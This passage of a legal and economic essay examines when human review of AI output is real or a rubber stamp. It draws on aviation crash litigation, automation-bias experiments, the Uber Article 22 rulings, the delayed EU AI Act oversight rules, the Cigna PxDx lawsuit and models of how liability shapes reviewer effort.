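The Russian pilots had full control of their aircraft and trusted a human over a machine that was right, which is the opposite of automation bias. They lacked a clear rule about which instruction took priority. German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the crew's decision to descend as the immediate causes. They also found that too few controllers were on duty, and that the instructions on TCAS from regulators, airlines and the manufacturer were incomplete and partly contradictory.

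In 2007 relatives of people on the Russian jet sued the American makers of TCAS, Honeywell and ACSS, in Barcelona, where the flight had been due to land. They alleged that TCAS should have reversed its instructions once both aircraft were descending, which would have told the DHL crew to climb. They also alleged that the makers had known since 1995 about a flaw in the software that controlled such reversals, and that the pilot's manual did not make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller. The three courts that heard the case reached different conclusions.

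| Alleged defect | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal of the instructions | Not proved | Proved | Proved |
| Known flaw left in the software | Not proved | Proved | Makers excused |
| Unclear manual | Proved | Proved | Proved |

The Supreme Court excused the software flaw because the makers had to build the version that American regulators had approved, and the regulators had not yet approved the correction. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with holding the makers liable for the missing reversal, which the correction was supposed to fix. The ruling on the manual is more persuasive because the pilots obeyed the wrong instruction, and the makers could have told them which one to obey.

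A warning in the manual protected Bendix in *Goldsmith*, but the court in the Barcelona case held Honeywell and ACSS liable for a gap in the manual. Developers of AI tools therefore have good reason to tell reviewers exactly what to do when the software and a colleague disagree.

*Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation* calls the judgment a landmark on product defects. The Spanish courts refused punitive damages because the makers had not intended harm. Podhurst, the families' law firm, says its lawyer doubled their compensation by persuading the court to apply the law of New Jersey and Arizona, where the makers were based.

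Other courts looked beyond the pilots. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* reports a ruling that Germany was liable to the Russian airline, although a Swiss company, Skyguide, was managing that part of German airspace. The reasoning resembles a non-delegable duty. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision stabbed the controller to death in 2004, before any court had considered how few people were on duty that night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including three managers, of negligent homicide.

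### Who pays and who takes the blame

Manufacturers, an airline and an air traffic company's managers faced legal consequences for these accidents, so Elish's idea poorly describes who is held liable. Airlines are vicariously liable for their pilots. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, an airline must also compensate the families of passengers who die, up to a fixed limit, even if nobody was careless. Above that limit, it can escape liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

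Her idea better fits the first months after an accident, when the operator's actions are easy to describe and the design faults are still unknown. That early blame can do lasting harm to a surviving operator, who may lose a licence or a career long before a court divides the responsibility. The French courts took 17 years to convict Airbus and Air France.

Pilot error also remains useful in disputes between companies, because a manufacturer that can attribute a crash to it shifts more of the loss to the airline, as the pilots' employer.

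These four accidents may make the law look fairer to operators than it usually is. Each killed dozens or hundreds of people, so there were official investigations, recovered flight recorders and enough families to support years of litigation. A wrong prescription usually injures one patient. No agency like the NTSB will examine the software, and the hospital and the developer hold the logs. What the designers knew is therefore less likely to be discovered in the pharmacist's case than in the Air France crew's.

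## What separates a real review from a rubber stamp

When a court examines a single wrong prescription, it may have little evidence except a log showing that a pharmacist approved the order. It still has to decide whether the approval was a real review or a rubber stamp, given without any check that could have changed the result. The answer affects how the loss should be divided between the pharmacist and the hospital that set up the review.

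### Four conditions for a real review

A reviewer needs the information to find an error, the time to use it, the competence to recognise the error, and the authority to change the result. If any of these is missing, even a conscientious reviewer can do little more than sign off on the result.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. They list time and resources among the things an organisation must arrange. They measure oversight by how much it reduces harm. This measure suits a hospital assessing a year of reviews, but it is a poor test of a single approval, because a careful pharmacist may miss a subtle error and a careless one may avoid harm by luck.

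A review can be real for one kind of error and useless for another. A pharmacist taking a quick look may notice a tenfold overdose but not a dose that is wrong for the patient's kidney function. A court should therefore ask whether the pharmacist could have found the kind of error that caused the injury.

A missing condition also helps identify who was at fault. The developer usually designs the approval screen, so it may be responsible for missing information. The hospital sets the pace, chooses and trains the pharmacists, and decides whether they may refuse an order. A pharmacist who had everything needed but approved the order without reading it is responsible for the rubber stamp.

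### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

A perfect reviewer can have the same high approval rate as a rubber stamp. If an AI drafts 10,000 orders and 100 are wrong, a pharmacist who reviews them perfectly will approve 99% unchanged. The table compares three pharmacists, assuming that any change to a wrong draft corrects it and any change to a correct draft makes it wrong.

| Pharmacist's behaviour | Drafts approved | Errors caught | Correct drafts spoiled | Final orders that are correct |
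|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the wrong drafts | 99% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Changes 100 drafts at random | 99% | about 1 | about 99 | about 98% |

The perfect pharmacist and the one who decides at random approve the same share of drafts, but the random one does more damage than a colleague who never reads the drafts. When the AI is usually right, a high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of a rubber stamp. The quality of a review depends on whether the reviewer rejects the drafts that contain errors.

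### A reviewer who may only approve or delay

Some reviewers can hold back a result but cannot change it. Whether that is enough authority depends on what happens to the held result. Suppose a pharmacist holds an order for an overdose. If the order then goes to a doctor who must reconsider it, the pharmacist can prevent the overdose. If the software releases held orders after an hour regardless, the pharmacist can only postpone it. Delay may also be dangerous when the patient needs the drug at once.

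*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026) tested how restricting a reviewer's choices affects their sense of responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble. They then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out options it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and afterwards participants rated how responsible they felt.

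Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. People rarely rejected every action, probably because doing so could not save the drone. The power to refuse may likewise mean little to a pharmacist if refusing leaves the patient without treatment.

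Nobody could have prevented the final crash, but participants who had a choice felt more responsible for it than those who did not. They were not drone operators and nothing real was at stake, but the result is still a reason not to treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as proof of control. A designer could exploit this effect by offering a second option that no sensible person would pick. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and think they should not satisfy a legal requirement for oversight.

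The group with one option also made more accurate decisions than the other groups, because the AI had left only the correct action in the first nine videos. When a machine is that reliable, a company may have to choose between the best results and a reviewer who has some influence.

### How often people catch a machine's errors

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI research by independent experts, discusses automation bias and cites an experiment with 2,784 people, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited participants online and showed them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had planted the errors in these figures.

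Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. They had the information, the authority to reject the figure and no strict time limit, but many lacked the competence. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, but greater motivation would not have given participants the understanding they lacked.

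Participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A hospital that makes pharmacists write an explanation for each refusal, but not for each approval, may discourage refusals in the same way. Participants who distrusted AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

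Professionals working in their own field often do better. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop the machine from giving them automatically. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low.

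The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, which was not necessarily wrong, because doctors still disagree about the best doses for sepsis. But if they stopped recommendations at the same rates when only 1 in 100 was unsafe, then out of 10,000 they would stop 83 unsafe ones and about 2,870 safe ones, too many safe ones for the system to be useful to a hospital.

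These conditions also made errors unusually easy to find. The doctors examined each patient and chose their own doses before seeing the AI's. They had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe. Doctors who see one error a month on a busy ward will probably catch a smaller share.

Other research also suggests that expertise helps. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people did an identification task with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy items, the predicted chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 18.2% for members of the public. Training may explain the gap, but so may the way the academy selects students.

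*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answer, who earn more by working quickly. A court should therefore be careful about using these workers' error rates to predict how a pharmacist would behave.

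Time pressure has mixed effects on how much people rely on machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that people relied on them more when rushed in some experiments and less in others. Reviewers with more time can check more thoroughly, but they may not do so.

Most of these experiments also last less than an hour, but reliance can build up over a longer period. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes research in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. By the time such a tool made mistakes, its users had become worse at spotting even obvious ones.

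### When the work grows faster than the reviewers

Programmers normally review one another's changes before adding them to a product, and the software they use keeps a record, so researchers can see what happens to review when AI increases the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double their output of code changes. The developers reached the target after ten months.

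By then the company was handling 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated review tools checked 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%.

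A reviewer who reads good code may have nothing to add, so an approval without comment can still be a real review. But when reviewers have twice as many changes to check and nearly all the extra approvals come without comment, some reviewers have probably stopped reading closely.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the company had not needed the reviews, or that the automated tools replaced them adequately. The evidence is inconclusive because developers usually reverse a change only when it causes a problem they notice soon, and a security hole could stay in the product for years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

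Data from other organisations suggest the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for the others. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes written by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review.

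A company that loses money because of such a defect could argue that the developer of the coding tool was careless. The developer would point out that the company chose to double its output without doubling its reviewers.

### Article 22 and the ride-hailing drivers

Under European data protection law, a decision can count as fully automated even if a person reviewed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has consented. A company can also avoid the rule by having a person make the decision, so courts have to decide how much that person must do.

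Under the European data protection authorities' guidance, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This covers three of the four conditions for a real review. The guidance does not mention the fourth, time, although considering all the relevant data requires it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for fraud, and the drivers asked how it had decided. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* reports that the App Drivers & Couriers Union brought the case on their behalf. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court found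 that these reviews were only a symbolic act.

Other details made Uber's defence harder to believe. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there had been no personal contact with the drivers. A reviewer who never hears the driver's side has little chance of discovering that the software misread a legitimate trip. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber told the drivers its decision was final, so a later complaint could not make up for a poor first review.

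On the same day, the court ruled on a claim by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, they wanted to know, among other things, how Ola calculated the "fraud probability score" it gave each driver. The court treated calculating the score as an automated decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having a loan officer who nearly always follows the score.

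The Amsterdam rulings gave the drivers a right to information. They did not divide responsibility for a loss, and a review that counts as symbolic under Article 22 is not automatically negligent. But an injured patient could use the same reasoning to argue that a hospital never really had a pharmacist check its orders. Access to similar information could also help the patient, and the court did not let Uber withhold the explanation as a trade secret.

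### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for human review apply before anyone is harmed. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or that form a safety component of certain products. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

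Together the two articles cover information, competence and authority. Neither expressly requires that reviewers have enough time, though a court could treat time as part of the "support" a deployer must give. A hospital that allowed its pharmacists twenty seconds for each order would find it hard to argue that it had supported them.

Article 14 also says reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the developer, while the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The developer can put a warning on the screen but does not control the hospital's staffing. Awareness is also a weak remedy, because a pharmacist may know about automation bias and still have no time to recalculate a dose.

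They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To show that a reviewer relied too much on a machine, a regulator has to know the right decision, and for many decisions, such as whom to hire, nobody does. Proof should be easier for a drug dose, which an expert can often calculate. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both the developer and the deployer be accountable for it.

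Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

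The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that date in its notice *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products that already need safety approval, listed in Annex I, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A prescribing system would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. Until then, a patient can cite the two articles only as an indication of what good practice will be.

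### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known American dispute about rubber stamps concerns the health insurer Cigna. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* repeats these figures. At that speed, 300,000 decisions would take about 100 hours. Software called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") picked out the requests, and doctors allegedly signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

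Six members of Cigna health plans sued the company in a federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed with Cigna, they say the company's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm and that its decisions broke federal law on employee benefits.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves and three plaintiffs' other claims as well. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he accepted evidence from a Cigna doctor that PxDx had not denied those three plaintiffs' treatment. The other three could still argue that Cigna had breached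 its duty to manage the plans in their interest and had competed unfairly under California law.

The plaintiffs suing Cigna had an advantage that an injured patient may lack. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), their claims went forward because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The court could therefore compare the alleged reviews with those rules, without first deciding how long a careful doctor needs for a review.

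Cigna may still be able to defend some of the denials. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a computer can compare the test and diagnosis codes, and a doctor may have nothing to judge. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a patient who was promised a medical opinion has not received one. A doctor who never opens the file also cannot notice an incorrectly entered code.

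No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The parties were still collecting evidence, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that arguments about whether the two can represent other members run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

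### Testing a review by its length

The easiest evidence to collect is how long each case was open. A very short time can rule out a real review. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the decision depended on the file, the doctor did not review the case. But an average can mislead. A doctor who studies ten cases for a minute each and then signs another 490 with a single click averages 1.2 seconds per case, although ten patients received some attention.

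A long review time proves much less. In the emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each table whether they judged it correctly or not, and their total time was not correlated with accuracy. However, slower participants did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Someone checking the logs also cannot tell whether a reviewer was reading or answering the phone. If a hospital disciplines pharmacists for approving orders in under thirty seconds, some will leave the order open for thirty seconds without reviewing it.

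### Comparing overrides with errors

An auditor can learn more from a reviewer's override rate by comparing it with the AI's error rate. If 2% of drafts are wrong and a pharmacist changes 0.5% of all drafts, the pharmacist has caught at most a quarter of the errors, and possibly fewer, since some of the changes may have spoiled correct drafts. In general, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

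To use this test, the auditor needs a reliable error rate. Another pharmacist could estimate this by carefully rechecking a random sample of drafts, but if the AI makes one error in 10,000 drafts, even a sample of 10,000 will contain only one error on average. The error rate may also change when the developer updates the model, or differ between a children's ward and a surgical one.

When errors are rare, an auditor can't judge a reviewer by the override rate over a short period. A pharmacist who reviews 4,000 drafts a month from that AI will see no errors in about two months out of three, and in those months even a perfect reviewer would override nothing. If a hospital sets a target for overrides, a pharmacist can meet it by changing drafts at random.

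An auditor can get better evidence if reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often a person starts with the right answer and then switches to the machine's wrong one. Mock jurors were also more lenient toward radiologists who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But this is impractical for someone supervising a car.

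### Planting errors

The most direct test is to put known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine. A hospital could insert incorrect orders for imaginary patients, with a safeguard to stop the pharmacy from filling them.

The result depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. If it planted only swapped digits, participants like those in the emissions experiment would score 82%, even though they would miss most errors that require understanding the rules. The planted errors should therefore resemble the AI's real ones, including the subtle ones, which is difficult when nobody has discovered the worst errors yet.

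Planted errors also change the behaviour they measure. Reviewers who know that some cases are tests may pay more attention, or learn to recognise the fakes. The extra attention is welcome if the hospital keeps planting errors, but a high score in a test week is weak evidence of how carefully reviewers worked in the weeks before it.

Small samples also make catch rates uncertain. A pharmacist who catches 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Measuring it to within about five percentage points would take roughly 200 planted errors. That precision matters because a claim can depend on whether careful review catches 80% or 90% of errors.

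A patient's lawyer would also need a blind test of other pharmacists to show how a careful one would have scored. If the other pharmacists also miss most errors of the kind that injured the patient, the hospital will have to explain why it relied on the review to catch such errors.

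## How liability changes the effort reviewers make

A pharmacist who has everything needed for a proper review may still not do one, because careful checking takes effort. One argument for holding reviewers liable is that they will check if they might have to pay for a mistake. Whether they do depends on how much they expect to pay, how often they think the AI is wrong, and how much effort a check takes.

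### When a careful check is worth its cost

Suppose a careful check of one order costs $60 of the pharmacist's time (*k*) and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 60% (an increase of *d* = 0.6). Suppose also that each wrong order that gets through causes an average loss of $100,000 (*H*), since most wrong doses do less damage than the one in the prescription example. Let *e* be the AI's error rate and *s* the share of the loss that the pharmacist expects to bear. The check saves the pharmacist more than it costs only if *s* × *e* × *d* × *H* is greater than *k*, so the error rate must exceed *k*/(*s* × *d* × *H*).

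| Pharmacist's share of the loss | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% (1 order in 1,000) |
| 50% | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| 25% | 0.4% (1 in 250) |
| 10% | 1% (1 in 100) |

The expected share depends on the chance of a claim as well as on the law. If only one injured patient in ten sued, a pharmacist legally liable for the whole loss would behave as if *s* were 10%.

Skipping the check is also best for society when the AI's error rate is below 0.1%. If the AI makes one error in 10,000 orders, a $60 check prevents an average of $6 of harm. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar comparison as a test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under his test, a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A court that treated every skipped check as careless would require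 some checks that cost more than the harm they prevent.

Liability works less well when a pharmacist underestimates the AI's error rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% but the pharmacist believes it is 0.05%. A check then seems to be worth $30 when it is worth $300, so the pharmacist skips it even under full liability. The penalty would have to be more than twice the actual loss to change that decision, and it would also push better-informed colleagues into wasteful checks. It would be simpler to tell the pharmacist the true error rate or to bring the cost of a check below $30.

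### Care taken in sequence

In a joint pipeline, the developer acts first and the reviewer responds. Economists have studied accidents with this structure since Donald Wittman (1981) and Steven Shavell (1983). A central point is that how much care the second party should take depends on what the first party did. Suppose the developer of the prescribing AI can add an automatic dose check that costs $1 an order and cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.05%.

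| Who checks | Cost of checking, per order | Expected injuries, per order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Pharmacist only | $60 | $200 | $260 |
| Developer only | $1 | $50 | $51 |
| Both | $61 | $20 | $81 |

The total cost is lowest when the developer adds the dose check and the pharmacist does nothing further. If the developer leaves out the check, the pharmacist should do it, because that cuts the total from $500 to $260.

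Putting the whole loss on the pharmacist, who had the last chance to prevent it, gives the pharmacist the right incentive in both situations. But the developer then has no direct reason to spend the $1, so the cost is likely to be $260 an order instead of $51. Courts would produce this outcome if they routinely treated a careless approval as a superseding cause. The hospital might still correct it by paying more for software that includes the dose check, if it can tell which software does.

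### When users trust the AI too much

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies a market in which the user has some idea of the AI's accuracy but may overestimate it. A developer without competitors chooses how accurate to make the AI and what to charge. The user decides whether to buy it, sees its prediction, and decides how hard to think about the case. In the paper's medical example, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill and the doctor works out whether treatment would help. The doctor treats the patient if the AI's prediction favours it, unless the doctor's own effort reveals that treatment would not help. The law divides any damages between the user and the developer, and both can afford to pay.

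If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, making the user fully liable gives the best possible result. The user bears the whole expected loss and so makes every effort that is worth its cost. The user will also pay more for a more accurate AI, so the developer can charge more for it. In the example above, a fully liable hospital would pay up to $210 more per order for the version with the dose check, which gives the developer ample reason to add it even though patients cannot sue the company.

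This fails when users overestimate the AI, because they make too little effort and the price they will pay no longer reflects the value of greater accuracy. Suppose the hospital believes that each version of the software makes only a tenth of its actual errors. It therefore doesn't have the pharmacist check either version. Without the pharmacist, the software's dose check saves $450 an order, but the hospital thinks it saves only $45. The developer would still add a feature that cost $1, but not an equally effective one that cost $100.

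Users can also overestimate how much the AI's accuracy improves. They then pay for improvements that are partly imaginary, and the developer spends too much on accuracy. Moving some of the liability from the user to the developer brings accuracy down towards the efficient level. The user then has more reason to make an effort because the AI is less accurate, but less reason because they bear a smaller share of the damages, so total effort rises only if the first effect is larger.

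If perceived accuracy rises more slowly than real accuracy, the AI is not accurate enough. Moving liability to the developer could then make it more or less accurate. The developer has a reason to reduce errors because it now pays for some of them. But users take less care when the AI improves, which adds to the damages and gives the developer a reason not to improve it.

The second case seems more likely when people already trust the tool. A user who thinks an AI is 99.9% accurate can barely raise that estimate, however much the AI improves. The model therefore gives only qualified support to the idea that developers should pay because users are overconfident. Developer liability can increase the user's effort in the model only by making the AI less accurate.

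Obidzinski and Oytana say that the conclusions of Wittman and Shavell do not apply directly, because a court cannot observe how hard a user thought about a case and so cannot judge that effort by a negligence standard. Real courts can observe some of it, since they may see from a log that a pharmacist never opened the record. In the model, the doctor also answers a different question from the AI, whereas a pharmacist who recalculates a dose is checking the AI's answer.

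### When buyers cannot see how accurate the AI is

A hospital may be unable to tell how much an AI developer has spent on reliability. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) builds this assumption into its model. An expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that benefits the expert but sometimes injures a client. The expert can buy a recommendation from an AI, which is right when it relies on sound information. When it hallucinates, its answer is random, so it is right half the time. The expert can pay to check for a hallucination, but checks find only some of them. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the expert knows only how good the technology is in general.

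If the expert is liable, the expert checks and chooses exactly as society would want. But the developer invests nothing, because it can't charge for an improvement the buyer can't see and it doesn't pay for the injuries. It would leave out even the $1 dose check. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the expert no longer chooses efficiently and usually checks too little.

Holding the expert liable is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to useful checking. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a graph. In a rough calculation using the values behind it, a liable expert would check recommendations from an AI whose starting accuracy was between about 57% and 95%. Expert liability gives the better overall result up to about 83%. Above that, developer liability is better, because the developer's investment is worth more than the checks it displaces. The values are only illustrative,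 so the exact percentages mean little, but the example shows why the best rule for a poor AI may be the wrong one for a more accurate successor, even when checking still has some value.

A better AI can also make outcomes worse by leading reviewers to stop useful checks. This happens in the model when the developer is liable, and the pharmacist example shows a similar effect. Suppose the pharmacist bears a quarter of the loss. At an error rate of 0.5%, the pharmacist checks, and the total cost of an order is $260. A new version of the AI cuts the error rate to 0.3%. A check is now worth only $45 to the pharmacist, so the pharmacist stops checking and the total cost rises to $300. A fully liable pharmacist would have kept checking, and the total cost would have fallen to $180.

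Better checking can backfire too. A developer that expects experts to catch more hallucinations has less reason to prevent them.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that holds the expert liable unless the expert checked, and otherwise holds the developer liable. Experts then check more than they would under the other rules, sometimes more than is worthwhile. If nobody can prove what a check found, and the expert has little reputation to lose, the expert may check only to shift liability to the developer, and then take the risky option even after discovering a hallucination.

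The users in this model don't know how much the developer invested, but they estimate risks correctly on average. Overconfident users would check less than the model predicts, which would further weaken the case for relying on user liability.

### Whether accountability makes people check

In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in a flight simulation with people who were not professional pilots. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. *Check the box!*, a paper about AI in hiring, cites a result of this kind as one of the few tested remedies. Participants overlooked problems the machine had missed because their vigilance faded, but they followed its wrong instructions partly because they thought it was more likely to be right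 than they were. Accountability should help more with fading vigilance than with a false belief about the machine.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on airline pilots who flew simulated flights in modern cockpits. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully. Pilots are already legally responsible for their aircraft, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. Extra liability could likewise have little effect on a pharmacist who already risks losing a licence.

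Wilkins notes in a thesis that there is little research on accountability in work with automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias.

### Experiments with bonuses and penalties

Automation bias may partly be a rational response to pay. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The person should accept the AI's answer whenever P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β), where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

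For example, suppose a person is right 90% of the time and their effort costs $1. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to $10, this person will accept any AI that is at least 80% accurate. If they add up to $100, the AI must be at least 89% accurate. Liability raises this threshold by raising the penalty. The researchers call the gap between the threshold and the person's own accuracy overreliance, but it is wasteful only if the person has less at stake than everyone affected. If only $10 depends on the answer, saving $1 of effort can be worth a small loss of accuracy.

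An experiment tested two bonuses on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Participants on standard pay earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a flat 3 pence bonus if they answered without accepting the AI's suggestion. A third group also earned 3 pence, but could get a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI was unsure.

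| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The flat bonus nearly eliminated direct acceptance of the AI's answers, yet accuracy fell slightly. One reason is that participants often chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer. They did this at a rate of 45.4% with the flat bonus and 17.3% with standard pay. Some would have reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they did it for the money. A hospital that rewarded pharmacists for every order they marked as "independently checked" could expect some to mark orders they had not checked themselves.

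The targeted bonus did better because it directed effort to the images where people had something to add. Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, though, and participants got through fewer images. The method also depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. If the prescribing AI proposed a tenfold overdose with high confidence, reviewing that order would earn no bonus.

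Liability is a penalty for errors, so the experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) is a closer test of it. In it, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was wrong half the time, and then made a final decision. They earned a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. For another third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

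The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. In the simple model, their *k* was higher and their *d* was close to zero. People do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so more thought may not have helped them. A penalty should improve accuracy more when a careful person can find the error, as when a pharmacist can catch an overdose by recalculating the dose.

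The time limit did more harm. Participants had 30 seconds but took an average of 20, and they were less accurate and worse at deciding when to follow the AI. Haduong and Smith think the countdown made participants anxious. If pharmacists react the same way, a hospital that sets a 20-second limit may get less than 20 seconds of checking.

All of these participants had only small sums at stake. Lawsuits are rarer, slower and far more expensive, and nobody can run an experiment that exposes some pharmacists to real lawsuits.

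### Lawyers who cite invented cases

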